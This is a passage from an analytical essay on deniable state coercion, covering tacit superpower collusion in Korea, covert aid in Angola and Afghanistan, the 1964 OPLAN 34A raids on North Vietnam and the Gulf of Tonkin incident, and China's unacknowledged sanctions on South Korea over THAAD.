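Collusion can keep a war small, but Carson acknowledges in the interview that it may also lead governments to intervene more often. A government runs less risk by intervening if it expects its rival to keep its role secret.

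### Silence toward a victim

In Korea, the United States kept its opponent's secret. When Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, it kept quiet about its own attack, and this affected the victim's choices more directly. Syria's leaders had little doubt that Israel was responsible, but because Israel did not boast, they could play the raid down at home, and they did not strike back. They also had their own reason not to complain loudly, since doing so would have drawn attention to what Israel had bombed.

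Syria's restraint fits Cormac and Aldrich's view that open secrecy helps states avoid escalation, but Syria was also the much weaker side and might have held back anyway. It also had to ignore only one incident, whereas Moscow and Washington had to ignore the same fight month after month.

Cormac and Aldrich give a later Russian example. In February 2018, dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria. Governments avoided acknowledging what had happened, which helped defuse a possible crisis between two nuclear powers.

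### Doubts about the theory

*Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (Goddard, 2020) collects reviews of Carson's book by three political scientists, all of whom admired it, and a reply from Carson. One reviewer, John Schuessler, notes that Carson's theory correctly predicts both what governments did and how they came to do it in 12 of the book's 16 interventions.

Schuessler nevertheless sees a tension in the theory, which requires a large war to be so terrible that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough to dominate their decisions. He asks why, if everyone dreads such a war, hawks have so much influence and rivals struggle to reassure each other. He suspects that modest stakes explain much of the pattern, because great powers fight secretly in wars they could lose without serious harm. He would not expect the same behavior if the United States and China fought over Taiwan.

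Carson replies that leaders who would never choose a large war can still blunder into one through a series of retaliations. The inequality partly supports him, since a small chance of an enormous loss is enough to justify silence. But this does not resolve the objection about stakes, because a government that considers defeat nearly as bad as a wider war has much less reason to keep the war small.

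Dan Reiter points out that military needs often determine whether a state intervenes secretly or openly. By October 1950 UN forces had overrun North Korea, and China could reverse that only with an army too large to hide. It still called the soldiers "volunteers." Carson agrees that logistics matter, but replies that a government can use such a label to deny even a visible ground intervention. Reiter also wonders why a denial should matter when everybody can see through it. He suspects that part of the answer is ordinary social behavior, such as people agreeing to ignore something embarrassing.

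Jessica Weeks doubts that secrecy is so attractive to an elected leader. A president who fights in secret will look passive to voters who want action, and if the story leaks, he will seem to have evaded the legislature. She observes that the book has only one significant case of a democracy intervening covertly without also intervening openly: American aid to the Afghan resistance from 1980. Americans were weary of war at the time and unlikely to push their president into another, so the case does little to support the argument about domestic hawks.

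Carson concedes that covert intervention can make a leader look idle, and says this may be why some leaders pair it with open action. Lyndon Johnson, for example, fought openly in Vietnam and covertly in Laos. Leaks can also help by showing hawks that the government is doing something. Weeks's objection applies less to Korea than to Afghanistan, because Truman was already fighting a large, very public war and few people could have accused him of doing nothing.

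Weeks also argues that leaders partly create the risk of escalation themselves by choosing dangerous interventions. If autocrats are both more willing to take such risks and better able to keep secrets, the type of government could explain why risk and secrecy occur together. Carson answers that the risk also depends on what opponents and third parties do, and that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all intervened covertly. These examples show that very different leaders use secrecy, but not that they use it equally often.

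### Covert aid in Angola and Afghanistan

In Korea, Washington and Moscow kept quiet about the Soviet pilots mostly to prevent a wider war. Carson and Yarhi-Milo ask whether a government can also use covert action to convince others of its resolve. They study two conflicts in which both superpowers intervened. In Angola, Washington and Moscow armed rival factions in the civil war that accompanied independence from Portugal in 1975. In Afghanistan, the United States and its allies armed the mujahideen, the rebels fighting the Soviet forces that invaded in 1979.

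They use process tracing, following a decision through the documents to see whether officials reasoned as the theory predicts. They draw on recently declassified records to examine both what the sponsors meant to convey and what the observers inferred. Their argument concerns two audiences that tend to see covert action even when the public does not: the local allies, who receive the weapons, and the rival power, which has intelligence services.

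They conclude that both audiences noticed the aid and took its costs and risks as evidence of resolve. O'Rourke argues that a target could instead take either the costs or the risks as evidence of a lack of resolve.

| Cost or risk | Why it might show resolve, for Carson and Yarhi-Milo | Why it might show weakness, for O'Rourke |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | The sponsor has spent resources that it cannot recover | Covert aid is cheaper than open intervention, and the sponsor does not have to account for it in public |
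| Counter-escalation | The sponsor accepts that its rival may respond with more force | Sponsors often choose secrecy in order to reduce that danger |
| Domestic politics | The leader goes ahead despite opposition at home, and so looks more hawkish than political rivals | The leader fears the public's reaction, and may back down if the operation comes to light |

Angola offers some support for both sides. Cormac and Aldrich, drawing on Carson and Yarhi-Milo's research, write that each superpower judged the other's commitment by changes in the amount of aid it sent. These changes would have been more informative than the fact of aid alone, because a sponsor that keeps sending more after its rival has matched the last increase is probably not just making a gesture.

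The American program in Angola, however, became public while it was still running, and Congress cut it off in early 1976. The administration had shown that it would take a political risk, but it could not keep the program going. A Soviet official who took the 1975 shipments as proof of lasting American commitment would have been wrong.

O'Rourke also complains that the case studies can seem circular, since sending covert aid shows that a government is willing to send covert aid in that dispute. Carson and Yarhi-Milo allow for broader messages, for instance that the sponsor would do the same in other crises, or that it wants to drive its rival out of a whole region. O'Rourke asks how a target could tell these messages apart, and how it would know that the sponsor meant to send one at all, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy, such as saving money or hiding hypocrisy. A target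 may infer from growing shipments that more will follow, but it can learn little from them about whether the sponsor would ever send its own troops.

Western aid to the Afghan resistance became an open secret. Ronald Reagan hinted openly that America was helping, and US senators toured the Afghan–Pakistani border. In 1980, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, had refused to deny that MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, was sending arms to Afghanistan. He reasoned that a denial would remove "an incentive on the Soviet Union to look for a political solution" and expose the government to criticism at home for not backing its words with deeds.

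Carrington wanted the Soviets to suspect British involvement, but he wanted to avoid the consequences of admitting it. According to Cormac and Aldrich, Britain was in effect hinting at more aggressive covert action than it was taking. This is a problem for the argument about sunk costs, because if a government can look more committed by declining to comment, a careful adversary should ignore the hints and count the weapons. Soviet intelligence may have been able to do that in Afghanistan, but a target with weaker intelligence could not tell a large secret program from a small one exaggerated by rumor.

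### Resolve and limits, but seldom a demand

The failure of the British raids in Borneo shows how much covert signaling depends on the receiver. Indonesian soldiers on the border almost certainly noticed the attacks, but Britain meant the message for people who could stop the incursions into Malaysia. In Korea, American intelligence intercepted radio traffic, compared it with other evidence and sent the president a considered judgment of what the Soviets were doing. Britain had relied on the Indonesian army to interpret the raids and report them upward in a similar way, but the army was unable to do so.

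Even when targets understood the message, it was usually simple. They learned that the sponsor cared enough to make some sacrifices, and often that it wanted to keep the conflict limited. They seldom learned what specifically they could do to end the pressure. Frank Wisner, who later ran the CIA's covert operations against Indonesia in 1957 and 1958, said it was time to hold President Sukarno's feet to the fire, a phrase that describes the pressure but not what Sukarno had to do to relieve it.

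The amount of aid a sponsor gives roughly indicates its resolve, and the places where it stops using force roughly indicate its limits. American analysts, for example, could infer a boundary from where Soviet fighters turned back. A sponsor's actions can sometimes convey Schelling's "stop where you are," because both sides can see where they are, but they cannot convey his harder demand, "go back."

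The Soviet MiGs changed American behavior by making daylight raids too dangerous for B-29s, though the United States kept bombing at night. This effect did not depend on the United States understanding or accepting a demand, so it was closer to brute force than to coercion.

Carrington's "political solution" came nearer to a demand, but Moscow could not tell from a shipment of rifles whether it had to withdraw completely, accept a neutral government or merely start talks. It also could not be sure that the weapons would stop if it complied. American officials faced the same difficulty in 1964, when they began covert raids on North Vietnam with a specific concession in mind.

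## American covert raids on North Vietnam in 1964

The United States used covert raids to press North Vietnam to stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas fighting South Vietnam's American-backed government. From February 1964 it trained, equipped and directed crews who attacked targets in the North under OPLAN 34A, a program that neither Washington nor Saigon admitted. In June a Canadian diplomat, Blair Seaborn, went to Hanoi and privately told the prime minister what Washington wanted. The attacks and the demand reached Hanoi separately, and neither government had to explain itself in public.

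### The purpose and scale of the raids

The fullest account is in the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. One part, *Military Pressures Against NVN* (2011), traces the program to May 1963, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, ordered a plan for "non-attributable" hit-and-run raids. The CIA had been sending agents and sabotage teams into the North since 1961, with disappointing results. The new plan listed 2,062 possible operations. According to the NSA, the agency that intercepts foreign communications, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara advised President Johnson to choose those offering "maximum pressure with minimum risk."

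Johnson wanted to know how plausibly the United States could deny the raids. A declassified Defense Department history posted by The Black Vault mentions a plan to develop a Vietnamese "national liberation movement" that would appear to sponsor them. The name echoed that of the National Liberation Front, the communist-led movement that Hanoi was backing in the South.

A committee under General Victor Krulak selected the least risky operations and arranged them in three phases over a year. The first, from February to May, combined spy flights, leaflets and radio broadcasts with about 20 destructive operations. Later phases would increase the attacks and extend them to economic and industrial targets. The committee reasoned that Hanoi was supporting the southern war with little harm to itself, and that because Hanoi valued its new industry, gradually increasing damage might persuade it to stop.

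Hardly anyone involved thought the operations were likely to change Hanoi's policy. The American commander in the Pacific believed that only air attacks and a few other operations could do so. The Board of National Estimates, which prepared the CIA's most authoritative forecasts, reviewed 13 of the operations and concluded that Hanoi would not change its policy even if all of them succeeded. Krulak's own committee thought that leaders hardened by years of war would not give in unless the damage was "of great magnitude."

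In January 1964, McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president what each adviser expected from the raids in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*. McNamara was highly enthusiastic, while John McCone, the CIA director, expected no great results. Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought 98 percent of the problem lay inside South Vietnam, but that raids would help convince Hanoi that the United States did not intend to quit. Such a signal of resolve is easier to send than a demand. Johnson approved the program on January 16.

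The raids started slowly. South Vietnam could manage only what officials called "pin pricks," and by the end of May its crews had carried out few operations successfully. The Joint Chiefs were somewhat encouraged by signs that Hanoi was spending heavily on its defenses, and they recommended continuing. In June and July the crews landed a few sabotage teams, seized junks and attempted underwater demolitions. In *Tonkin Gulf and the Escalation of the Vietnam War*, Moise (2019) judges the raids too small to have had any real impact.

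### Why the raids stayed small

Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador in Saigon, had a more ambitious plan, in which a secret emissary would tell Hanoi to call off the Viet Cong, offer it food and other economic aid, and threaten it with air strikes that the United States would never publicly admit. In May he suggested that, if the Viet Cong committed a sufficiently serious terrorist act, South Vietnamese planes should bomb a target in the North just before the emissary, a Canadian, arrived. He wrote that the aim was to change the behavior of Ho Chi Minh, North Vietnam's president, because destroying him might bring someone worse to power.

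Rusk (1964), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Vietnam*, replied that this was not feasible. Foreign observers in the North would notice any attack that did significant damage, and South Vietnamese officials might leak it. Then "the finger would point straight at us," and Johnson would be in a worse position with Congress and the public than if he had acted openly. Washington therefore planned larger attacks on the assumption that it or Saigon would acknowledge them.

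If Rusk was right, the raids probably could not be both deniable and painful enough to move Hanoi. In December 1963, the CIA's analysts had already warned that at least three of the first operations were too big for Saigon to deny plausibly. Krulak's committee replied that South Vietnam might gain by claiming some of them. The State Department's representative objected and wanted only operations that both governments could deny.

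Secrecy also hid the raids from people Washington wanted to encourage. Because Washington would not publicize the attacks, Lodge (1964) needed North Vietnam to do so. He complained on June 5, in *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State*, that it would help in Saigon, and perhaps in Laos and Thailand, "if there were some screams from North Viet-Nam."

### Seaborn's first visit to Hanoi

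Seaborn was Canada's delegate to the international commission supervising the 1954 Geneva Agreements, which had divided Vietnam, so he could travel to Hanoi without attracting much attention. The Pentagon Papers' *Settlement of the Conflict* (2011) reproduces his instructions and many of his reports. Canada had to carry the messages faithfully but did not have to endorse them. Its prime minister, Lester Pearson, had told Johnson that he would have great reservations about nuclear weapons but could understand careful conventional strikes on the North if the messages achieved nothing.

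American officials also drafted a much tougher version, assuming that Washington had already decided to attack if Hanoi refused. They held it back while Seaborn first sounded out the North Vietnamese.

| | Delivered June 18 | Drafted June 1, not delivered | Delivered August 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Keep within the territory assigned in 1954 | End all armed resistance in the South | Abandon the "present course" in South Vietnam and Laos |
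| **Deadline** | None | One week | None |
| **Threat** | The North would suffer the greatest devastation if the war escalated | Air and naval attacks until Hanoi agreed | The North could expect to "suffer the consequences" |
| **Assurance** | No American bases, no attempt to overthrow the government, hints of economic benefits | Food aid, trade, diplomatic recognition, US forces down to 350 advisers within a year | Further hints of economic benefits |

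The undelivered draft was the most complete coercive message of the three versions. It let Hanoi hide its concession by using secret communications to order the Viet Cong to stop, and Washington would judge compliance by whether the fighting ended. If Hanoi wanted no public agreement, the United States would announce its own concessions gradually over three months so that they would look less like part of a bargain. But none of the three versions offered to end the covert raids.

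Prime Minister Pham Van Dong received Seaborn for an hour and a half on June 18. He listened without interrupting, then set out what he considered a just solution: American withdrawal, a neutral South Vietnam with the National Liberation Front taking part in its politics, and eventual peaceful reunification. Seaborn asked whether he understood that the United States saw the conflict as a test of its resolve against guerrillas worldwide. Pham Van Dong laughed and said he did, but that the stakes were just as high for the other side.

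Pham Van Dong also said he was glad to hear that the United States did not intend to attack the North. Seaborn corrected him, saying the United States might have to if Hanoi pushed it too far. The correction was accurate, but it turned a reassurance Pham Van Dong had just accepted back into a threat.

He complained of American overflights and of "commando units bent on sabotage" crossing from Laos, though he may not have meant the OPLAN 34A teams. He raised this as a grievance about American conduct in Laos and did not suggest that it gave him a reason to reconsider the war in the South.

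Seaborn reported that Pham Van Dong had understood the message and how seriously Washington meant it. He was less sure that Hanoi believed the United States would carry the war north, since that might start a world war. He found no war weariness, and thought the leaders were convinced that no level of military action would bring the United States success. He warned that three days in such a closed society were a poor basis for judgment. A State Department official who reviewed the exchange in 1965 was a little more hopeful, and thought its tone left some room for progress at a later meeting.

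### From the July raids to the Gulf of Tonkin

On the night of July 30, boats from the OPLAN 34A force attacked two North Vietnamese islands, Hon Me and Hon Nieu. North Vietnamese torpedo boats went looking for the raiders. The next day the American destroyer Maddox began a separate intelligence patrol along the same coast. On August 2, three of the torpedo boats attacked the Maddox in international waters, 28 miles offshore. The attack left only a bullet fragment on the destroyer, which drove the boats off with help from a nearby carrier's aircraft.

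A second volume of the Pentagon Papers' *Military Pressures Against NVN* (2011), covering July to October, concludes that the local North Vietnamese commander had almost certainly mistaken the Maddox for a South Vietnamese escort. Different American headquarters ran the raids and the patrols, and the patrol's commander did not know where or when the raids would take place. Such separation helps keep an operation secret, but it also meant that nobody on the spot was responsible for how the two activities looked together, and Hanoi took them for one operation. North Vietnam correctly believed that the American government was behind the raids, but wrongly thought the Maddox had taken part in them.

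In a protest on August 3, Washington warned Hanoi of "grave consequences" if it made another unprovoked attack. That same night, raiders bombarded a radar station and a river mouth on the North Vietnamese coast, so Hanoi had no reason to see the next clash as unprovoked.

On August 4 the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack. Their commander soon doubted that many of the reported torpedoes were real, and blamed "freak weather effects" and an overeager sonar operator. Johnson ordered air strikes on North Vietnamese patrol boats and their bases anyway. For decades the NSA maintained that the attack had happened, based on 15 intelligence reports. A later history by the agency drew on 122 reports and found that no attack had taken place.

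In his television address that night, *Gulf of Tonkin Response*, Johnson (1964) described hostile actions against American ships "on the high seas." In *President's Message to Congress* the next day, Johnson (1964) called the attacks deliberate. Congress almost unanimously passed a resolution supporting his policy in Southeast Asia. In its 1971 articles on the Pentagon Papers, The New York Times reported that the administration had pushed the resolution through without revealing the raids.

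Senator Wayne Morse asked whether the Navy had supported the raids. McNamara answered that the ships "had absolutely no knowledge of it." Sources differ on what the Maddox's crew knew. The Defense Department's *Chronology of Events* describes the ship drawing away from the scene during the July raid, while the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Gulf of Tonkin Incident (Part 1)* describes it as covertly supporting the raids with radio intelligence. But McNamara knew about the program, which he had recommended to the president. Even if he was right about the ships, his answer misled the senators about why North Vietnamese boats had come out to fight.

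Officials were franker about the raids in private. Johnson brought them up in a telephone call with Robert Anderson, a former Treasury secretary, according to a transcript on the website that reproduces Lodge's telegram. In a Pentagon memo written after the first clash and published by the State Department, officials considered responding by sending OPLAN 34A crews against North Vietnamese naval bases, though the crews' boats probably could not have carried out such an attack. In September the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 314* (1964) ordered that future patrols be "clearly dissociated" from the raids.

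The deniable raids in the Gulf of Tonkin led within a week to open American bombing, whereas Moscow and Washington had contained their secret air war over Korea through tacit collusion. The raids gave North Vietnam a reason to shoot at an American ship, and because Johnson would not admit to the raids, he could present the shooting to Congress as unprovoked aggression.

### Seaborn's second visit

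Seaborn went back to Hanoi on August 13 with a message about the clash. In it, Washington denied that any American destroyer had been associated with an attack on North Vietnamese islands and professed to be completely baffled by Hanoi's motive. The first draft warned that if North Vietnam persisted, it could expect "to continue to suffer the consequences." Rusk then urgently cabled Saigon to delete "to continue." He gave no reason, but the phrase may have come too close to admitting that Hanoi was already being punished.

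More importantly, Seaborn had instructions to leave out the message's last two points, that Hanoi knew what it must do to restore peace and that Washington would be watching for its response. They were vague, but they came closest to explaining how the pressure could end.

Pham Van Dong was furious and said that Washington was carrying the war north because it had reached an impasse in the South, and that Johnson was trying to outbid his Republican opponent in the coming election. He expected more attacks because both motives would remain whatever Hanoi did, but he still wanted to keep the channel open. Seaborn saw air-raid drills and new trenches in the city, but thought the prime minister was angry rather than worried and genuinely believed that events were going his way.

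### Four explanations for the failure

Suppose Hanoi put the chance of heavy American attacks at *r* if it refused the demand and at *c* if it complied. Let *H* be the damage from such attacks, and *V* the value to Hanoi of continuing the war in the South. Giving in made sense only if

(*r* − *c*) × *H* > *V*.

An unclear message would have left Hanoi unsure of *r*, or of what counted as complying. The threatened harm may have been too small (a low *H*), the demand too large (a high *V*), or the assurance unconvincing, so that *c* was close to *r*. If Hanoi had put *r* at 0.8 and *c* at 0.5, the threat would have been only three eighths as strong as with a fully believed assurance.

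The documents give the least support to the explanation that the message was unclear. Pham Van Dong knew who was threatening him and broadly what they wanted, and he answered the point about American stakes with one about his own. But he did not hear that the raids were part of the threat, or that they would stop if he complied. He also had no deadline, which made it easy to wait.

There is much better evidence that the harm was too small. The CIA's analysts and Krulak's committee predicted this before the raids began, and the raids fell short even of the plan. But greater harm did not quickly change Hanoi's mind either. When Seaborn returned in March 1965, after open air strikes had begun, Pham Van Dong was too busy to see him. Seaborn gathered that Hanoi was not seriously concerned about the strikes and that it took them as a sign that Washington wanted a conference to get out of a lost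 war. The Joint Chiefs would have said that these strikes were also too weak. According to the Pentagon Papers' *Part IV C 3*, they consistently argued that only dramatic force would work, while most civilian officials preferred to increase force gradually.

The demand was large. Hanoi would have had to give up a war it expected to win and postpone reunification, which Pham Van Dong called a fundamental national drama. It may also have been unable to comply. An American interagency group doubted in March 1964 that Hanoi could call off the Viet Cong, and intelligence analysts wrote in May that the main sources of communist strength in the South were local.

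By complying, Hanoi would also have admitted to running a deniable intervention of its own. In talks that began in December 1964, French officials asked a North Vietnamese representative, Mai Van Bo, whether Hanoi would end its subversion in the South. He was embarrassed and evasive, and the American embassy in Paris explained that saying yes would have amounted to a confession. The French suggested that Hanoi make a promise about its future conduct without admitting anything about the past. They had received no answer by late January.

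The evidence suggests that American assurances lost credibility over the summer. In June, Pham Van Dong seemed willing to accept that the United States did not want to attack. By August he expected attacks regardless of what he did, and with reason. Later that month the Joint Chiefs proposed provoking Hanoi to justify an air campaign. Johnson's senior advisers put off the idea in September, mainly because South Vietnam was too weak.

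Washington also wasted its best chance to show restraint. In *Telegram From the Embassy in Vietnam to the Department of State*, Maxwell Taylor, who had replaced Lodge as ambassador, asked for guidance on the raids after the Gulf clash. On August 7, Washington told his embassy to suspend them, and the pause lasted into October. The United States could hardly offer the pause as a sample of what compliance would bring without admitting that the raids were its own, and Seaborn's message on August 13 did not mention the pause.

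The documents therefore best support the explanation that the raids failed because they did little harm while the United States demanded a great deal, and that from August Hanoi's disbelief in American assurances added to the problem. Deniability contributed by limiting how much damage the raids could do and by keeping them out of the bargaining. It does not explain the whole failure, since Hanoi also held out against the open bombing that followed.

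The timing supports the same conclusion. A 1969 State Department study, published by the National Security Archive, found that Hanoi had probably decided in the spring of 1964 to send its own forces south. If so, it decided while the raids were under way and before Seaborn arrived. The first units reached the South late that fall, but the Americans did not realize they were there until March 1965.

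## China's undeclared sanctions on South Korea in 2016 and 2017

On July 8, 2016, South Korea and the United States announced that they would install an American missile-defense system, Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), in South Korea. China had publicly opposed the plan. Over the following year, South Korean companies lost stores, customers and licenses in China, but the Chinese government denied that it was punishing anyone. Beijing made its demand in public, whereas in 1964 Washington had concealed both its raids on North Vietnam and the demand that went with them.

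### The dispute over THAAD

Seoul wanted THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles, as protection against North Korea. China worried that the system's radar might see deep into Chinese territory and weaken China's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, according to *Deny, Deflect, Deter* (Reynolds and Goodman, 2023), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. Chinese leaders also thought South Korea was joining an American effort to contain them.

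China first tried to prevent the deployment, which was deterrence in Schelling's terms. After the main components arrived in April 2017, it could succeed only through compellence, by getting South Korea to send them back. To comply, Seoul would have had to publicly reverse a decision it had made with the ally that protects it.

### Inspections, verbal orders and boycotts

*Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute*, an article by Darren Lim and Victor Ferguson in The Asan Forum, dates the first scattered reports of retaliation to August 2016 and the peak to March and April 2017. The table lists the main measures.

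| Target | What happened | Chinese explanation | Effect in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotte Mart supermarkets | Inspectors closed 74 stores | Mostly fire-safety violations | Sales fell 77 percent |
| Tourism | Officials told travel agents to stop selling group tours | No ban, only public feeling | Chinese arrivals fell 48 percent |
| Entertainment | Officials told booking agents and distributors to drop South Korean acts and shows | No ban, only public feeling | Cancelled concerts, no licenses for new video games |
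| Cars | State media encouraged boycotts | Consumers' own choice | Hyundai and Kia sales in China fell more than 30 percent |

Lotte, one of South Korea's largest conglomerates, suffered most because it had given up a golf course for the THAAD site. Within days of the agreement, its duty-free shopping websites went down for more than six hours, an outage the company blamed on Chinese cyberattacks, according to KSL's *Candy, makeup, K-pop get doused amid China's ire over THAAD*. Chinese authorities also halted a $2.6 billion Lotte development in Shenyang over alleged fire-code violations.

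In all, 87 Lotte Mart stores closed. Reynolds and Goodman attribute all the closures to the authorities, but Lim and Ferguson say Lotte closed 13 of the stores itself because business was bad. Lotte lost an estimated $1.78 billion in 2017 and announced the next year that it was pulling Lotte Mart out of China.

Chinese officials restricted tourism to South Korea through spoken instructions. In October 2016 the national tourism administration reportedly urged travel agencies to send 20 percent fewer tourists there. In March 2017 it told them to stop selling group tours or face fines and the loss of their licenses. South Korea's tourism agency learned of the order from Chinese travel agents, and the administration did not immediately answer questions from the Associated Press (2017). Publicly, the administration only advised travelers to choose their destinations carefully, after China alleged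 that South Korea had obstructed Chinese visitors to Jeju.

The broadcasting regulator seems to have given similar verbal orders about entertainment. The pop group EXO and the soprano Jo Sumi had concerts cancelled, and new South Korean films and television shows stopped receiving approval.

China could also point to public anger as an explanation. Time reported that 3,400 Chinese passengers on a cruise ship refused to get off when it arrived at Jeju. Some of this anger was probably genuine, which made it easier for the government to deny responsibility. In March 2017, Chinese representatives said at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that THAAD had "triggered strong feelings in the general public in China."

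The measures severely hurt a few industries but did modest damage to the South Korean economy as a whole. The Hyundai Research Institute estimated that South Korea lost $15.6 billion in tourism revenue. Reynolds and Goodman think this is too high because it ignores other tourists who may have come instead. On Jeju, Chinese arrivals fell 46 percent in March 2017, yet the total number of visitors rose because more South Koreans went there. The Bank of Korea estimated that the measures reduced economic growth by only 0.4 percentage points. South Korean exports to China grew by about 14 percent in 2017, since China did not restrict the semiconductors and other components that its own factories needed.

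### Why South Korea understood

Only the Chinese authorities could order the fire inspections that closed Lotte's supermarkets in China, so it was clear who was responsible. China acknowledged the inspections but denied that it was using them to punish South Korea.

South Korea could infer the motive from the timing and the targets. Lotte faced fire inspections soon after it provided land for the missiles. Travel agencies across China stopped selling tours almost immediately, which Lim and Ferguson take as a sign of coordination. This was implausible deniability, and the state-run Global Times made it even less plausible. In February 2017 the newspaper came close to explaining both the punishment and the reason for denying it when it argued that consumers should do most of the sanctioning, because the WTO and a free trade agreement with South Korea restricted what the government could do.

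South Korea could not tell which of its companies' troubles were part of the punishment. China refused subsidies for electric cars with South Korean batteries throughout the dispute, but it had also refused some before the THAAD announcement. Customs officers returned documents that spelled the port of Busan as "Pusan." They may have had orders to be difficult or may have guessed what their superiors wanted.

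Local officials made Beijing's signal harder to read. *Why China's Foreign Economic Coercion Has Been Relatively Ineffective* (Miura 2024) compares two Chinese cities. Chengdu's leaders cancelled an EXO concert and took back offices promised to South Korean start-ups, apparently without explicit orders from Beijing. They were politically vulnerable, and South Korean trade and investment amounted to only 0.26 percent of the city's economy. In Xi'an, where the figure was 3.61 percent and the leaders were more secure, officials held a public signing ceremony with Samsung at the height of the dispute. South Korean executives in the two cities could have reached opposite conclusions about how angry Beijing was.

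### What China gained by denying the sanctions

Deniability gave China some protection from trade litigation. WTO rules restrict discrimination against another member's goods, and a published order punishing South Korea would have been easy to challenge. South Korea brought a complaint to the WTO in March 2017 but did not pursue it because it feared losing Chinese cooperation against North Korea's nuclear program. Influence over North Korea may therefore have protected China more than its denials did.

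Other disputes provide better evidence that denials help. China reportedly stopped selling rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, to Japan in 2010, but never announced a ban. Reynolds and Goodman write that Japan decided against a WTO case because the ban was unannounced. Australia later brought cases over barley and wine, after China published duties on both. But denial did not always prevent a challenge. The European Union requested WTO consultations over an embargo on Lithuania that China would not admit to.

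China could also adjust the pressure without publishing anything. It began with a 20 percent cut in tourists and banned group tours five months later. It introduced few major new measures after May 2017, when Moon Jae-in, who had campaigned on reopening talks with China, won South Korea's presidency.

Finally, China could end its sanctions without reversing a formal decision, because it had avoided what Fearon calls tying its hands. A government that has announced sanctions over a missile system may look weak if it lifts them while the system is still in place. China had announced none, so it could describe the return of tourists as a sign that relations had improved.

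The denials also limited what China could do. Officials could pressure a handful of state-owned travel agencies, but a 2015 survey had found that only about 40 percent of Chinese tourists in South Korea came on group packages. More than 4 million Chinese visited in 2017 despite the ban. To keep them at home, Beijing would have had to ban flights or require exit visas, which Lim and Ferguson note would have been far more disruptive. Either measure would also have been much harder to blame on public feeling. American officials had faced a similar limit with the 1964 raids.

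### The October 2017 settlement

On October 30, 2017, South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, told the National Assembly that the government was not considering more THAAD batteries or joining an American missile-defense network. She added that cooperation with the United States and Japan would not become a military alliance. These positions became known as the "three noes." The next day, China and South Korea announced that they would repair relations.

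China denied imposing sanctions, so it could hardly promise to lift them. Instead, the two sides agreed to bring exchanges in all areas "back on a normal development track," a phrase quoted in CSIS's *China & South Korea End THAAD Dispute*. This wording let China imply an end to the punishment without admitting that there had been any.

South Korea was just as reluctant to admit a concession. Its statement, quoted by Capital FM (2017), said it had only "reiterated its positions that it had publicly stated." But a Chinese spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said she hoped South Korea would "honor its commitments," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *South Korea and China work to mend strained relations*. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, brought up the commitments again at a later meeting. Seoul's account did not mention THAAD, though The Diplomat (2017) noted that Seoul did not contradict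 Wang either.

Each government could therefore describe the deal at home as it liked, but neither could easily hold the other to it. According to *Beijing wags finger at Seoul on Thaad, Three Nos*, no official statement from either country spells out the three noes. Jeong reported in *China Responds to THAAD 'Three No's Agreement' Denial* that the South Korean negotiator, Nam Gwan-pyo, said in 2020 that they had been neither a promise nor an agreement, and that a Chinese spokesman replied that the two countries had reached an agreement. Moon's successor, Yoon Suk Yeol, also called them an explanation of South Korea's position.

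South Korea also had trouble checking whether China had kept its side of the bargain, because China had never published a list of sanctions to compare with what it had lifted. Tourists returned, but two years later Chinese regulators had still not licensed a new South Korean video game. In 2018 booking agents said they could easily arrange South Korean concerts in Guangzhou but not in Shanghai.

### Whether the coercion worked

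Measured against China's original demand, the coercion failed, because the THAAD battery stayed. The disagreement is over what the three noes were worth.

Li Mingjiang, a security analyst quoted in RSIS's *Strategic Calculations Could Be Behind Chinese Efforts* (2017), said the three noes gave China some assurance, and that China may have realized it could not get THAAD removed completely. Some South Koreans thought their government had conceded far too much, and APLN's *Controversy Over "Three Noes" on THAAD and National Interest* describes critics of Moon who considered the three noes a disgrace. On this view, China obtained limits on what might follow the first THAAD battery, even though it failed to get that battery removed.

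Miura, however, sees no meaningful concession. Mitchum argues in *More Harm than Good* that the sanctions did little to change Seoul's decisions and damaged relations between the two countries. During the dispute, South Korea began seeking more trade with India and Southeast Asia to reduce its dependence on China, and Yoon later promised a tougher line toward Beijing. Reynolds and Goodman rate the immediate result for China as mixed and the strategic result as a loss.

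China probably gained something from the sanctions, but not much. Removing THAAD would have meant a breach with Washington while North Korea was testing missiles, and a loss of 0.4 percentage points of growth did not justify that. The three noes were a much smaller concession, since the government said it had no plans to do any of those things. The sanctions may not have been the only reason for them, because Moon already wanted better relations with China and both countries wanted to work together on North Korea.

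### How typical the case is

China usually imposes sanctions without acknowledging them, as it did with South Korea. Ketian Zhang's *Just Do It* (2024) counts 31 episodes of Chinese sanctions or threats of sanctions between 1990 and 2023. In 27 of them, China carried out sanctions that it did not acknowledge. In the other four, it openly threatened American companies over arms sales to Taiwan but did not follow through. Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade* describes a 2026 book by Victor Cha and co-authors that collects more than 600 cases. Its count is higher partly because it includes pressure on companies and individuals.

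Zhang argues that China denies sanctions mainly because of WTO rules, and imposes them without warning because it cannot threaten sanctions it intends to deny. She examined more than 250 Chinese articles on economic sanctions. One, from 2012, said that import and export bans were intentionally vague so that China could deny breaking the rules. Another, from 2005, recommended keeping such measures within WTO rules years before China began using them often, so the concern about those rules was not an excuse made up afterward. These are the views of scholars and analysts, and do not prove what China's leaders were thinking. Other researchers emphasize China's wish to look peaceful, and Miura notes that it has long condemned formal sanctions as a tool of Western dominance.

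THAAD is hard to reconcile with Zhang's argument. She expects China to announce sanctions when it can invoke the WTO's national security exception, and a missile-defense radar would seem to qualify. She offers a possible answer, which is that Chinese legal scholars read the exception as requiring a connection between the restricted goods and the security threat. China could claim such a connection when it threatened companies that sold weapons to Taiwan, but it would have struggled to find one between a radar and supermarkets or package tours.

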